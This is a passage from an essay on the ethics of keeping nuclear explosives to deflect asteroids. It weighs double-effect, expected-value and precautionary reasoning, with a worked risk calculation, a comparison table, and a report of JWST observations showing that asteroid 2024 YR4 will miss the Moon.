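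These results matter for the ethics because a 60-metre asteroid did not require a nuclear explosive. Having one would offer an advantage over other methods only against larger objects, or against those that astronomers find too late for anything else.

Barbee and colleagues also considered an accidental version of the deflection dilemma, in which an attempt to save the Moon sends the asteroid into the Earth. The asteroid's path had to shift by at most about 2,600 kilometres to miss the Moon, but by about 250,000 to hit the Earth, and a push that strong would almost certainly have broken the asteroid apart. However, they note that a nuclear explosive can usually speed an asteroid up or slow it down, while a ramming spacecraft can usually only slow it. That extra control would help a saboteur as much as a rescuer.

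### One stock of explosives, three verdicts

Suppose a government proposes to keep ten nuclear explosives, solely for use against asteroids.

Under double effect, much depends on whether having a nuclear explosive is wrong in itself. Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons, and the prohibition treaty bans other nuclear explosive devices as well. Anyone who extends the condemnation to every such device will reject the plan at once. Others will ask what the government really intends, and they have reason to, since Strauss openly gave Plowshare, a peaceful programme, a second purpose. A sincere government should be willing to store the explosives under international guard, without missiles that could carry them to a city. Uniacke's argument would require something like this even of a sincere government, because it can foresee that a later government might misuse the explosives.

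In an expected-value calculation, a technology's military origin matters only as evidence about what may happen next. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 10 million chance of an asteroid that would kill a billion people unless a nuclear explosive stopped it, and that the explosives would work half the time. Keeping them ready would save an average of 50 lives a year. It would cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people by more than 1 in 20 million. If nine times out of ten astronomers would find the asteroid early enough for an explosive to be built from scratch, a ready-made stock would save only five lives a year, and the limit would fall to 1 in 200 million, a change in risk too small for anyone to detect.

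The calculation also depends on what other states have. While thousands of warheads exist, engineers could adapt one for use against an asteroid, so ten more would add very little protection and probably very little danger. In a disarmed world, those ten would be the only nuclear explosives left, which would make them far more useful for that purpose and far more tempting to steal or seize.

The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both keeping the explosives, because they might start a war, and giving them up, because an asteroid might come. This contradiction is an example of Clarke's paradox. The Wingspread version gives a clearer answer because it requires the government to show that its plan is safe, which it probably could not do. A military origin is a fair reason to insist on that burden of proof, since states have already disguised weapons work as peaceful.

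| Option | Double effect | Expected value | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for asteroids and track them | Permissible | Worth doing | Worth doing |
| Fire an existing warhead at an asteroid that will kill millions and that nothing else can stop | Permissible | Worth doing | Worth doing, except on the strong version, which forbids every option |
| Test new, larger explosives with no threat in sight | Hard to justify | Probably not worth it | No |
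| Keep extra explosives while states have arsenals | Only if asteroids are the real aim | Little difference either way | No, if the burden of proof is on the government |
| Keep the last explosives in a disarmed world | Depends on whether having them is wrong in itself | Depends on risks nobody can measure | Depends on which disaster one considers |

The verdicts on the first three options hardly depend on the method. Searching is the least controversial, and it has already worked. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found 2024 YR4 again when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, calculated from these images that the asteroid would miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres and would not hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Telescopes can show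 that most alarms need no explosive, and they give more time to prepare for the others.

The methods lead to different conclusions about keeping a ready-made stock of nuclear explosives, and more accurate risk estimates would not settle the difference. Someone who thinks having a nuclear explosive is wrong in itself will not change their mind because the risk turns out to be 1 in 200 million. A government that wanted to keep the last ten explosives in a disarmed world would be asking everyone else to trust its purpose for centuries, and designs and stockpiles often outlast the governments that made them.
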